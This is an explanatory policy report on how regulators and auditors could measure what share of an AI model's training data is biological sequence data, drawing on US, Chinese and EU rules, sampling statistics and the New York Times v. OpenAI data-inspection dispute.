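# Verifying What Share of an AI Model's Training Data Falls in a Regulated Category

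## Rules that classify AI models by their training data

Governments often decide which AI models a rule covers by how much computing power was used to train them. Some rules also set stricter terms for models if most of their training data belongs to a category that concerns the regulator. The share of training data in a category is hard to check because a finished model is a file of numbers that doesn't list the data used to train it.

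The best-known rule of this sort is the US Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), usually called Executive Order 14110. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports from companies that build very large models. Until the Secretary set other criteria, developers had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained "using primarily biological sequence data". The reports had to cover the developer's training plans, who held the finished model and how they guarded it, and any red-teaming, meaning tests in which people try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model.

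### What the threshold measures

Developers call the numbers inside a model its weights, or parameters, and training is the process that sets them. A program feeds the model a stretch of data, has it predict a missing or following piece, and adjusts the weights slightly so that the next prediction comes out better. The pieces are tokens: word fragments in ordinary text, often single letters in a DNA or protein sequence. All this takes arithmetic, and the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, is the usual measure of how much computing a model took. A rule of thumb for the common designs is

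training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

so a model with 100 billion parameters that reads a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Most of that usually goes into pretraining, a long first stage on broad data. Shorter stages on narrower data, called fine-tuning, come afterwards.

Biological sequence data represents molecules as strings of letters. DNA sequences use four letters, one for each chemical base, and protein sequences use about twenty, one for each amino acid. The measles virus genome, a string of about 16,000 letters, is sequence data, but a textbook chapter about the virus is not. Models trained on sequence data can predict a protein's folded shape, propose new proteins, or find the stretches of DNA that switch genes on and off.

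The order doesn't explain the thousandfold gap between its two thresholds, but it is probably there because specialised models need less computing. A general model trains on law, cooking, software and many other subjects, so only a small share of its computing goes to biology. A model trained only on proteins uses all of its computing on them, so it can become good at proteins while staying far smaller than a chatbot. A threshold meant for chatbots would not cover it. The concern is that such a model could help somebody design a dangerous pathogen, though how much it would help is disputed. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) points out that somebody still has to synthesise and test the model's designs, which may not be viable.

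Executive Order 14110 defines "floating-point operation", "integer operation" and "omics", but not the two terms on which its lower threshold depends, "primarily" and "biological sequence data". "Primarily" most naturally means more than half, but it is less clear what unit to count in. A composition share (the fraction of a model's training data that falls in a given category) can be measured in tokens, characters or distinct records, and the result depends on the unit. It is also unclear whether sequence data includes a protein's three-dimensional coordinates or a sequence inside an English instruction. The lower threshold also fits badly with the "dual-use foundation model", the concept around which the order built its reporting duties. By definition, such a model is trained on broad data and works across a wide range of contexts. The lower threshold covers "any model", including protein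 models, which meet neither condition.

### What became of the rule

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) that would have made the reports quarterly. Its regulatory text contains the general threshold of 10^26 but no biological threshold. The bureau mentions the biological threshold only in the discussion before that text, where it defers models above 10^23 to "a separate survey". It did not make "primarily" more exact. The bureau was more specific about computing power. Under a note in the draft, companies would count one multiply-accumulate step as two operations, and the definition of training explicitly includes both pretraining and fine-tuning. The draft has no comparable instruction for counting data.

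The White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025), a letter to the Speaker of the House, confirms that Executive Order 14148 revoked the earlier order on January 20, 2025.

The phrase survived in Treasury rules that, since January 2, 2025, have restricted American investment in companies in or connected to China that work on certain technologies. Pillsbury's *Prohibited and Notifiable Transactions*, a law firm's chart of the rules, shows a ban on investing in a company that develops an AI system trained with more than 10^25 operations, or with more than 10^24 "using primarily biological sequence data". According to The National Law Review, investors must notify the Treasury about systems below those thresholds if training took more than 10^23 operations. Military and surveillance uses aside, investing in a company that develops a system trained with between 10^24 and 10^25 operations is therefore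 illegal if most of the training data is biological sequence data, and otherwise only requires notifying the Treasury.

This rule requires an American investor to find out the share from outside the Chinese company, where it is hard to learn what went into a model. In its final rule, the U.S. Department of the Treasury estimated that there would be 318 potentially covered transactions a year across all the technologies concerned, and assumed that investors would carry out due diligence on each. The department received about 100 notifications in the first 21 months, according to its *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026).

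That last document is a proposal to replace the current rules. It was issued on October 22, 2026 and is open for comment until December 7. According to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026), the new rule would ban investment in covered companies that develop any "super intelligence system", replacing the present tiers based on end use and computing power. If the Treasury adopts it in that form, the biological threshold would presumably disappear, because the ban would already cover the systems it applies to. Biotechnology would become a separate prohibited sector, with coverage based on activities such as engineering organisms to make toxins or drugs. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) notes that the existing rules remain in effect until the Treasury issues new ones, which it must do by about March 2027. Even then, the proposal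 would keep the old rules in force for activities that took place under them, so someone may still have to establish the share of training data in the regulated category for a past deal.

Apart from investment controls, federal law does little to regulate biological models. The Congressional Research Service reports that, as of November 16, 2026, Congress had enacted no legislation giving any agency broad authority over AI, in biology or in general. Two executive policies from 2026 cover related activities. The White House's July policy on high-risk life sciences research does not restrict purely computational work, including the development of models that could design new biological agents, unless an "entity of concern" takes part. Its November policy on DNA synthesis requires recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy from certified suppliers who check customers and orders. That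 policy places duties on suppliers and buyers, but not necessarily on the people who build the models.

Judging by their published descriptions, none of the pending proposals would bring back a test based on training data. Of the Senate bills that the Congressional Research Service discusses, S. 4069 comes closest, because it would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write definitions and standards for biological datasets. The bill is meant to prepare the data for use in AI, but a regulator could borrow the definitions. S. 3952 concerns standards and evaluation tools, and S. 4363 would extend the next biodefence threat assessment to engineering biology. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that a bipartisan House draft of June 2026 would place duties on large developers concerning "catastrophic" risks and would, for three years,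 bar state laws aimed at model development. Those duties depend on the size of the developer and the severity of the risk. The European Union and California require developers to disclose some information about their training data, but these disclosure requirements do not classify models by that data.

### Which models fell on which side

*Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, published by the research group Epoch AI in 2024 while the order was in force, is the fullest study of how the 2023 threshold would have worked, and it covers nearly a hundred models. The clearest case above the threshold was xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model that researchers at Tsinghua University and the biotechnology company BioMap trained between January and June 2023 using 768 Nvidia A100 chips. It has 100 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion protein tokens, which by the formula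 above comes to 6 × 10^23 FLOP. That is six times the threshold and roughly the training compute of GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Under the Treasury's rule, the same model would require notification but would not be banned.

More than a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of the 10^23 threshold. Epoch AI also found that the computing power used to train biological sequence models had grown eight- to tenfold a year over the previous six years. At that rate, the successors of those models would have reached the threshold in about a year. The rule covered very few models when the President signed the order, but it would soon have covered much of the field.

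The composition share was hardly in doubt for any of these models, since their developers had trained them only on biological sequences. Galactica-120B is harder to classify. It is a language model for science, trained mostly on text with more than 10^23 operations, but its developers included material from the protein and gene databases UniProt and RefSeq. Because the sequences were a minority of the data, Epoch AI judged that the lower threshold probably did not apply. The group reached the same view of Llama-molinst-protein-7b, a small general language model that its developers fine-tuned on instructions about proteins. The fine-tuning was entirely biological in purpose, but biological data is a small part of the model's total training data, including pretraining.

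Epoch AI called this a potential gap in the order. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP typically reads about ten trillion tokens. The public databases held about seven billion protein sequences, which would come to 1.4 trillion tokens, or 14% of the total, assuming 200 letters per protein and one token per letter. A developer could therefore train on every known protein and keep the protein share far below half. Yet if computing divides in proportion to tokens, the proteins alone would have used 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, fourteen times the reporting threshold for a purely biological model. Epoch AI concluded that such a model might match or exceed the abilities of the smaller specialised ones.

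A developer can use the same arithmetic to avoid the rule. One that plans to train on a trillion protein tokens can add slightly more than a trillion tokens of ordinary text, which brings the protein share below one half. The model still trains on all the protein data, and its training compute stays far below 10^26 operations. Training costs roughly double, however, and without that expense this would seem to me the more serious weakness of a majority test.

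The result of a majority test depends as much on the amount of non-biological data as on the amount of biological data. The test also assumes there is a single model to measure, but *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) observes that scientists now combine biological models with general-purpose reasoning models and agents.

### Sorting data by hazard

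Counting all biological sequences alike is also a problem because most of them are harmless. In UniProtKB, a major protein database, 97% of entries come from cellular organisms and 2% from viruses, only some of which are known pathogens. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes regulating the small dangerous part and leaving the rest open. Its Biosecurity Data Levels sort data by what a model could learn from it.

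| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below; most biological data | No restriction |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have nuclei) | Managed access |
| BDL-2 | Host range, spread between species and evasion of detection, for virus families that could cause animal pandemics | Accredited identity |
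| BDL-3 | Transmissibility, virulence, immune evasion and resistance to treatment, for virus families likely to infect humans | Approval of the use |
| BDL-4 | Enhancement of such traits beyond known natural strains, for families likely to cause human pandemics | Pre-screening |

The case for the scheme rests on a few experiments in which developers left viral data out of training. The protein model ESM3 did noticeably worse on virus benchmarks when trained without viral proteins. Evo 2, a genome model trained without the viruses that infect eukaryotes, was poor at predicting how mutations affect viruses that infect humans. Some of the researchers behind the proposal then fine-tuned Evo 2 on human-infecting viruses, and it got better at predicting viral sequences withheld from the fine-tuning and at identifying variants of the COVID-19 virus that escape immunity. Evidently, adding a modest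 amount of data late in training can improve a model's abilities considerably.

Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that the upper levels rest on an unproven assumption that the danger comes from functional data, meaning measurements that link a sequence to what the virus does. Some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and if that holds widely, the levels would need revision. The proposal covers only newly created data, so the large public archives would stay as they are. An independent Pathogen Data Board would turn the levels into objective rules, stating for instance which virus families and what quantities of data count. Jassi Pannu, a co-author, told Axios that the concern is not with off-the-shelf chatbots (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026).

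Under the 2023 order, an auditor had to determine whether a category made up most of the data, and a moderate error in the count seldom changes that answer. Under a rule based on hazard levels, the auditor would have to determine whether a small category is present at all. A random sample that easily settles the first question can miss a few thousand records among billions, which may be the only records relevant to the second.

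### What an auditor has to establish

Under either kind of rule, the developer makes a claim about its data and the auditor has to confirm three separate facts.

The first, category, is that the developer has sorted the data correctly. Someone has to decide whether a file of protein structures is sequence data, or whether a viral genome belongs in BDL-1 or BDL-3, then apply those decisions to billions of records with few errors.

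The next thing to verify is completeness, meaning that the developer has disclosed all the data it used. Suppose it discloses a trillion tokens, 30% of them biological. Biological data would be the majority only if the developer had hidden more than 400 billion further tokens of biological sequences, since (0.3 + 0.4) / (1 + 0.4) is one half. Undisclosed data on that scale leaves traces in storage and computing bills. Under a hazard rule, a single hidden file could be enough to change the model's classification.

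The last is correspondence, meaning that the disclosed data is the data used to train this model. A developer could hand over a dataset from a different model, or lower the biological share by adding text that was never used in training. The auditor could then read every record, agree with every label, and still calculate the wrong share for the model.

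## Counting the share when the auditor can see the data

An auditor who can read all of a developer's training data and decide whether each record is a biological sequence still needs a unit of measurement to calculate what share of the data is biological. The choice of unit can put the same model above or below a majority threshold.

### One model, several shares

Take a hypothetical model with 15 billion parameters. Its developer trains it on 600 billion tokens of English text, at about four characters per token, and 900 billion tokens of DNA, at one letter per token. The developer has only 300 billion distinct letters of DNA, so the model reads them three times. Training takes

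6 × (15 × 10^9) × (1.5 × 10^12) = 1.35 × 10^23 FLOP

which is above the 10^23 threshold in Executive Order 14110. Whether the developer would have had to report the model therefore depends on whether the data is "primarily" biological. The table gives the answer in six units. For the last two rows, assume that the text consists of web pages averaging 1,000 tokens.

| What the auditor counts | DNA | Text | Biological share |
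|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens read in training | 900 billion | 600 billion | 60% |
| Characters read in training | 900 billion | 2,400 billion | 27% |
| Distinct tokens | 300 billion | 600 billion | 33% |
| Distinct characters | 300 billion | 2,400 billion | 11% |
| Distinct records, if DNA comes in stretches of 100,000 letters | 3 million | 600 million | 0.5% |
| Distinct records, if DNA comes in fragments of 150 letters | 2 billion | 600 million | 77% |

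Records are the worst unit, because the result depends on how the files were arbitrarily divided. This is a practical problem in biology, where many protein sequences come from metagenomics, the sequencing of all the DNA in a sample of soil or seawater at once. Epoch AI notes that most entries in these databases lack one end of the protein or the other. Counting records gives each fragment the same weight as a complete protein.

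Counting distinct tokens makes some sense if the concern is how much biology a model could learn, since it probably learns less from its third pass over a genome than from its first. But the auditor then needs a rule for when two sequences count as the same. Public protein databases overlap heavily, so Epoch AI added up only the parts it took not to overlap and arrived at about 7.5 billion sequences, or 7.1 billion if it swapped one archive for a smaller database drawn from it. Developers also group similar sequences before training and thin out each group, so the number of "distinct" proteins depends on how much similarity they allow. Some developers train on the same material in separate stages. xTrimoPGLM-100B, the large protein model that exceeded the 2023 threshold, was first trained on 1.1 billion metagenomic sequences together with a better-curated collection called UniRef90, and then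 on a less repetitive subset that favoured UniRef90.

For a rule that also has a computing threshold, tokens processed in training seem the best fit. Training takes about the same amount of arithmetic for each token, so repeated passes add to the FLOP total just as new data does. It would be odd for a regulator to count those passes toward the computing threshold but leave them out of the data share.

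Counting tokens lets the developer change the share by choosing a different tokenizer. Some DNA models treat six letters as one token. If the developer in the example did the same, its 900 billion letters would become 150 billion tokens, and the biological share would drop from 60% to 20%. Training would take 6.75 × 10^22 FLOP, so the model would also fall below the computing threshold, despite being trained on the same DNA. A count of characters would not change, but it would give text more weight simply because English words are long. A regulator could avoid both problems by setting a fixed conversion, for example by counting each DNA letter and every four characters of English as one unit, regardless of the developer's tokenizer.

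### What belongs in the category

The auditor also needs a definition of biological sequence data, and the borderline cases are large. Epoch AI's database of biological models, which held 383 models in May 2026, accepts models trained on any of four kinds of data: sequences, molecular structures, measured properties such as fitness or pathogenicity, and data about cells. The executive order's wording covers only sequences.

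A protein structure file records the positions of a molecule's atoms. It usually contains the sequence too, but the coordinates take up far more room. If the auditor counts whole files as sequence data, the training data of a model trained on structures falls overwhelmingly in the regulated category. If the auditor counts only the letters of the sequence, most of that data falls outside it, even though structures are arguably more informative than sequences about what a protein does. Annotations are also hard to classify, because they are text about biology. In a well-studied protein's database entry, the notes on its function, binding sites and place in the cell can be longer than the sequence.

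Computer-generated data needs its own rule. The two big collections of AI-predicted structures hold 772 million and 214 million entries, according to Epoch AI, while the main archive of experimentally determined structures holds about 213,000. Developers can produce artificial sequences just as easily. Suppose that a third of the DNA in the example came from another AI model. If the auditor reclassifies those letters as non-biological, the share falls from 60% to 40%. If the auditor leaves them out of the calculation, the share falls to exactly 50%, which is not a majority. Excluding every sequence that a computer produced would go much too far, because most known protein sequences were translated from DNA or RNA by a program that applied the genetic code. A workable definition would have to either separate that mechanical step from generation by a model or include both. Including both is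 simpler, and a model can presumably learn biology from realistic artificial sequences.

Sequences also appear inside ordinary documents. A paper with 40,000 characters of prose might print a gene of 1,600 letters. An auditor who labels whole documents would call the paper text and count no sequence data, while one who marks passages would count about 4% of its characters. The percentage would be higher in tokens, because DNA contains few of the words in an English tokenizer's vocabulary and so gets split into short pieces. Marking passages is more accurate, and software can do it fairly easily, since long runs of A, C, G and T hardly ever occur in prose. The regulator would only need to set a minimum length.

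These questions have workable answers, even if some are arbitrary. A rule based on hazard is harder to apply. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) argues that nobody can pick out in advance the data points that would let a model make a dangerous prediction, such as how to make a virus more virulent, while keeping those it needs for related beneficial predictions. It also argues that the main alternative, excluding large swaths of data, is impractical. If the report is right, an auditor can't label records by how dangerous they look. The label has to depend on something visible in the record, such as the virus family or the type of measurement, that somebody else has already judged to be a good proxy for danger.

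### Later stages of training, and added text

A developer can train a general model on text and then fine-tune it on biology. Suppose the 15-billion-parameter model is pretrained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text and then fine-tuned on 100 billion letters of DNA. The total is again 1.5 trillion tokens and 1.35 × 10^23 FLOP. The fine-tuning data is 100% biological, but that stage uses only 9 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a tenth of the threshold. The two stages together use enough computing to pass the threshold, but less than 7% of their data is biological. The developer therefore has nothing to report, whether the stages are counted separately or together. To cover such a model, a regulator would have to combine the data share of the last stage with the computing of both, and nothing in the order suggests that this was intended. The Commerce Department's 2024 draft included fine-tuning in its definition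 of training, which suggests counting the stages together and so leaving these models out.

Adding text can also take a model out of the category, as the previous section showed for a model trained only on biological data. The developer in the worked example is already partway there and needs slightly more than 300 billion additional tokens of text to bring the biological share below half, which raises its computing bill by 20%. Web text is cheap to obtain, so computing is most of the added cost.

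How much extra computing this kind of dilution takes depends on the unit. A developer who starts with 900 billion DNA tokens and no text has to add 900 billion text tokens to reach one half by tokens read, which doubles the computing. If the regulator counts distinct tokens, 300 billion are enough, for a third more computing. If the regulator counts characters, 225 billion are enough, for a quarter more, because each text token contains four characters. This is another reason to prefer counting tokens read in training.

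In this example, the DNA alone accounts for 8.1 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the 10^23 threshold. The model reaches the threshold once the developer adds about 211 billion tokens of text, and it stops being mostly biological at 900 billion. The developer must therefore report only if the amount of text falls between those two figures, even though the DNA is the same in every case.

A regulator could avoid this by dropping the share and setting a threshold only for the compute spent on biological data, calculated as 6 × parameters × biological tokens. Adding other text would not change the result. The auditor would still need a reliable count of biological tokens. But such a rule would cover many general models. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP would reach a 10^23 FLOP threshold if only 1% of its tokens were biological sequences. Whether this is a flaw depends on whether such a model is as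 capable in biology as a specialised one, as Epoch AI suspected.

### How large a sample the auditor needs

Once the definitions are fixed, the auditor can estimate the share without reading all the data. The auditor picks a random number between one and 1.5 trillion, finds the token at that position in the training data, and reads enough of the surrounding record to tell whether the token belongs to a biological sequence, since a single letter A could come from anywhere. After repeating this many times, the auditor uses the fraction of draws that landed in biological sequences as the estimate.

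If the true share is p and the auditor makes n independent draws, the estimate will fall within

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

of the truth 95% of the time. The margin is widest when p is one half. To bring it down to two percentage points there, the auditor needs

n = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.02² ≈ 2,400 draws.

Sampling is very attractive here because the formula doesn't include the size of the dataset. The same 2,400 draws are enough for 1.5 trillion tokens or 15 trillion.

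An auditor who only wants to know whether biology makes up most of the data can often stop sooner. If the true share is 60%, about 100 draws will usually put 50% outside the margin of error. If it is 51%, the auditor needs nearly 10,000, because halving the distance to the threshold quadruples the number of draws required. A developer who aims for just under 50% therefore makes the audit more laborious, but this is not a serious problem.

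Sampling is poor at detecting rare categories. If 3,000 draws turn up no dangerous virus sequences, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that such sequences make up less than roughly 0.1% of the tokens, because at 0.1% the chance of missing them every time would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%. In the example, 0.1% is 1.5 billion tokens, enough for more than 90,000 genomes the size of the measles virus. To have a 95% chance of drawing from one such genome that the model was trained on once, the auditor would need about 280 million draws.

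At that point, scanning everything with a program makes more sense. The distinct data in the example is about 2.7 trillion characters, or 2.7 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. A full scan has no sampling error, but it finds only what the program can recognise, so the auditor needs a list of the sequences of concern or a classifier that detects them. A classifier also makes errors, and these don't shrink as the sample grows. The auditor has to estimate them from records labelled by hand and correct the count.

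Two mistakes would ruin even a large sample. The first is to draw records instead of tokens. If DNA is stored in stretches of 100,000 letters, only one record in 200 is biological (see the table), even though most of the training tokens are DNA. The auditor must select each record with probability proportional to its length multiplied by the number of times it appears in training. The second mistake is to draw tokens in clumps. A run of 2,400 neighbouring letters from one chromosome counts as only one observation when estimating the share.

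The formula also requires random draws. A developer who chooses the draws can produce any share it likes, and one who learns the positions in advance can manipulate the share almost as freely by changing the files. To be safe, the developer should hand over a fixed list of files and their lengths before the auditor generates the random positions.

### Sampling in China's rules for generative AI

China already has sampling rules for training data. They cover harmful and illegal content, but the task is similar because it also involves estimating what fraction of a huge dataset belongs to a category.

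TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from China's national cybersecurity standards committee, sets two tests. In the first, people examine at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, and at least 96% must be free of 31 listed risks. These risks include inciting the overthrow of the socialist system, discrimination, and copyright infringement. In the second, software checks at least 10% of the data with keywords and classifiers, and at least 98% of the data checked must pass. Companies submit the results when they register a service with the authorities.

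The successor is a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, in force since November 1, 2025. Its English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), has the same sample sizes and pass rates, but the assessor now applies them separately to text, images, audio and video. The tests appear in an appendix marked "for reference". The main text has a separate rule for individual sources, such as a website or a purchased dataset. The developer must sample each source before collecting from it and again afterward, and may not use the source if more than 5% of the content in either sample is illegal or "unhealthy". The assessor later reviews at least a tenth of the records of these checks. For data that the developer collected itself, the assessor also draws at least 1,000 items and looks for a timestamp and a source.

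The hand check is statistically well designed. With 4,000 items and a failure rate of 4%, the margin of error is about 0.6 percentage points, so a dataset with 5% bad items would almost never pass and one with 3% would almost always pass. The software check uses such a large sample that nearly all of its error comes from the keywords and classifiers. Neither document explains why the pass rate is higher for the software check, but it is probably because software misses some bad items. If a classifier catches only half of them, a dataset with 4% bad items will appear to have 2%.

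The same effort would be more than enough to test whether most of the data is biological, since labelling 4,000 random tokens would estimate a share near one half to within about 1.5 percentage points. However, the Chinese rules count "data items" without weighting them by length, so a one-line comment counts as much as a book. That hardly matters when the aim is to keep bad items scarce, but it would make a measure of the data's composition meaningless. The 4% tolerance is also far too generous for dangerous sequences, because it would allow 60 billion tokens of them in the worked example.

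The weakest point is that a company can choose its own sample, because TC260 lets it assess itself instead of hiring an outside agency. If it does so, its legal representative and the people responsible for the overall assessment and for its legal part must all sign the report. This is useful because it makes someone answerable for a false result. The 2025 standard's translators, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also doubt that the authorities can enforce its stricter measures when Chinese AI companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly.

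### Court-supervised inspection of OpenAI's data

An auditor can also be an opponent in court, as in the copyright litigation in New York. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and several other publishers followed. They wanted to know which of their articles OpenAI had used in training, and called this question "foundational" in a joint letter to the judge. They were looking for a small category in a very large dataset.

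According to OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), the company pretrained its models on a filtered version of Common Crawl, a public index of billions of web pages, and on new datasets that it built from other websites. It wanted a broad mix of content rather than any one kind, and the pages included news articles. OpenAI therefore probably had no separate news folder that would show the share of news in the data. A developer that collects data this way has no reason to sort it into a regulator's categories, so the sorting has to happen during the audit.

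Most public detail about the inspection comes from one side's account, a motion in which the News Plaintiffs (2026), as the publishers jointly call themselves, asked the court to punish OpenAI for obstruction. In February 2024 the Times requested, among other things, a list of every data sample in the training sets. OpenAI offered inspection instead. After months of negotiation, OpenAI told the court in September 2024 that it had no tools to search the datasets efficiently. It proposed a "sandbox", a single room in San Francisco with laptops on which the publishers could search for themselves. The court ordered OpenAI to set it up.

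The publishers say that there were nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week, and that OpenAI refused to install some of their software and shut down searches that were still running. The best-known incident came on November 14, 2024, when OpenAI engineers erased the search results stored on one of the two virtual machines that the publishers were using. In a later letter, the publishers' lawyers said that they and their experts had spent more than 150 hours searching since November 1, according to eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Accidentally Deleted Potential* (2024). eWeek's *OpenAI's Shocking Blunder*, citing the court papers, reported that the publishers had to redo weeks of work. But OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says that the Times had asked for a change to the machine's setup, and that the change wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive where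 the Times should not have been storing its searches. It also says that no data was lost and that the Times only had to run the searches again.

In both accounts, the inspectors were working on the developer's machines and lost results when its staff changed something. The News Plaintiffs then spent three more months negotiating searches for OpenAI, the party under inspection, to run on their behalf.

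The rules for inspecting Microsoft's data are public in full. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order Re* (2025), an agreement the judge approved in March 2025, covers only data for post-training, the stages after pretraining. Microsoft took the position that it had no part in the other stages. Inspectors give five days' notice and work on a secured laptop in a secure room. They normally work during office hours, but if they ask in advance, Microsoft must make a reasonable effort to let automated searches run around the clock. They may use their own software if they deliver it a week ahead and Microsoft approves it, and Microsoft may not unreasonably refuse. They may not bring phones, cameras or drives into the room. Microsoft may watch from outside the room to make sure nobody copies anything.

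The order bars inspectors from copying training data into their notes but lets them write down statistics, such as hits, file sizes and match scores. This is restrictive for a copyright case, because lawyers need the text itself to prove copying and must request printouts of limited portions, which Microsoft can dispute. The rule would suit a composition audit quite well, because an auditor of biological data needs only the number of tokens of each kind and a tally of the random draws, and can leave every sequence in the room. Developers often object to audits because their data is a trade secret, but the Microsoft rules suggest that auditors can inspect the data while keeping it secret.

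### When the developer supplies the sample

The same lawsuit produced a dispute about sampling. The publishers wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles. They asked for 120 million ChatGPT conversations and eventually accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million. OpenAI reported to the court that its expert found 24 cases of word-for-word reproduction in that sample, a rate of 0.00012%. Conversation logs record what the model wrote, not what it learned from, but sampling training data would raise the same difficulty.

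For a rare category, precision depends much more on the number of hits than on the number of draws. Twenty million draws are enough to estimate a share near one half to within about 0.02 percentage points, but with only 24 hits, the true rate could plausibly be about a third lower or a half higher than the estimate. At the same rate, the larger sample would have contained around 144 hits, which would have cut the relative error from about 40% to 16%.

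The News Plaintiffs also object to how OpenAI assembled the sample. They say OpenAI replaced more than a million of the selected conversations, about 5%, because it had kept deleting logs, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. They argue that the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had looked up articles online. OpenAI rejects the accusations and, in its reply, accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history", according to *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (MLex, 2026). *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (Mealey's, 2026) reports its argument that the publishers have based their case on routine practices and mischaracterised events.

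Whoever is right, a developer who replaces 5% of a sample can shift an estimated share by at most five percentage points. That rarely changes the outcome of a majority test, unless the share is close to one half, but it can greatly change the result for a rare category. If the million missing conversations had contained 24 further cases, the true count would have been twice what the expert found.

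The publishers' most serious allegation is that OpenAI had been able to search its training data and logs for their content all along, and had already done so. They say this emerged in a second, court-ordered deposition of an OpenAI employee in April 2026. OpenAI also disputes this account. An auditor can hardly judge such a claim from inside a sandbox, because only the developer knows what tools and earlier analyses it has.

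### What the files leave open

Two competent auditors with the records and clear definitions should arrive at nearly the same count. Access to the data therefore largely solves the problem of deciding what belongs in the category. It does much less to establish that the data is complete, since the developer decides what to provide. OpenAI offered the publishers the pretraining data that it "locates after a reasonable search". Microsoft reserved the right to add data if it found more, and the publishers could ask for data they learned about in some other way. These are ordinary terms for a lawsuit, but an auditor who relies on them is trusting the developer to know and disclose everything it used.

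Correspondence is also an open problem, as the worked example shows. An auditor who opens the developer's files finds 600 billion tokens of text and 300 billion letters of DNA, so the data is 33% biological. The 60% figure depends on the model having read the DNA three times. The number of passes is set in the training program, and the files are identical whether it is one or three.

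## Statements by the developer: dataset attestations and public summaries

The developer knows how many times it trained its model on the DNA data, so the easiest way to find out is to ask. In a dataset attestation, a named party states what the training data contains and is accountable for that statement, usually because it has signed it or filed it with an authority. Tax returns work similarly. The state accepts most people's figures, audits a few and punishes those who lie.

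A developer's statement about its training data is weak evidence if it is vague. "We trained on diverse data" is true of almost any model, so a developer risks nothing by signing it. A percentage without a unit is also vague, because the developer in the worked example could honestly report a biological share of 11%, 33% or 60%. Even a precise statement is weak evidence if nobody can check it or if the penalty for a false one is trivial. Under the 2023 order, developers would have reported to the Commerce Department, and knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. The public disclosure laws now in force in Europe and California rely on fines and civil penalties.

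Researchers designed detailed forms before governments did. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed "datasheets for datasets", a questionnaire for whoever compiles a dataset, which asks how many items of each type the dataset contains. Google's data cards serve a similar purpose. A datasheet could give the biological share directly, though probably in records, the worst unit. But it describes only the dataset, so it doesn't show how much of the data a developer used to train a model, or how often. Datasheets are also voluntary, and developers often don't complete voluntary documentation. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites a survey of the model-sharing site Hugging Face in which only 44.2% of models had a model card, the equivalent document for models.

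### The European Union's public summary

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form they must use. It covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning.

This duty does not apply to most purely biological models. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The protein model xTrimoPGLM-100B meets the first condition but not the second. The form matters more for mixed models, such as the one in the worked example, which was trained on 600 billion tokens of English and three passes over 300 billion letters of DNA. The table shows what a reader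 would learn from that model's summary.

| Part of the form | What the developer must give | What it would reveal about the DNA |
|---|---|---|
| Types and amounts of data | A size band each for text, images, audio and video; an approximate size for anything "other" | The amount, but only if the developer lists DNA as "other" |
| Public datasets | Names of those above 3% of the public data of the same type; a general description of the rest | The name of a large archive, without its size |
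| Licensed datasets | Whether there are any, and the types of data | Almost nothing |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description | Perhaps that they contain biology |
| Scraped websites | The top 10% of domain names by amount of content | Whether they include sequence databases |
| User data | Which services it came from | Almost nothing |
| Synthetic data | Types of data, and the models that generated it | Perhaps that a DNA model generated some of it |
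| Other sources | A description in words | Perhaps that the developer used its own laboratory data |

The middle size band for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. If the developer counts DNA as text, it has 900 billion distinct tokens and ticks this band, as it would without the DNA. If it lists DNA as "other" and enters 300 billion letters, a reader can work out only that the biological share of distinct tokens is between about 3% and 99.7%. The developer may give an approximate size for its text in another unit instead of ticking a band, and a reader could then estimate a share close to the true 33%. Nobody could work out the 60% figure from the form, because it covers the data before training begins and the three passes happen during training.

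This vagueness is deliberate. To protect trade secrets, the Commission chose not to require the "exact mix and composition of data sources".

The 3% rule for public datasets is more informative than the size bands, but it also depends on how the developer classifies DNA. If DNA counts as "other", the developer compares each archive with the rest of its public data of that type and has to name almost any large one. If DNA counts as text, the threshold rises with the amount of public text. A developer with 10 trillion tokens of public text could include 300 billion letters of DNA from a single archive, as much as in the whole worked example, without naming it.

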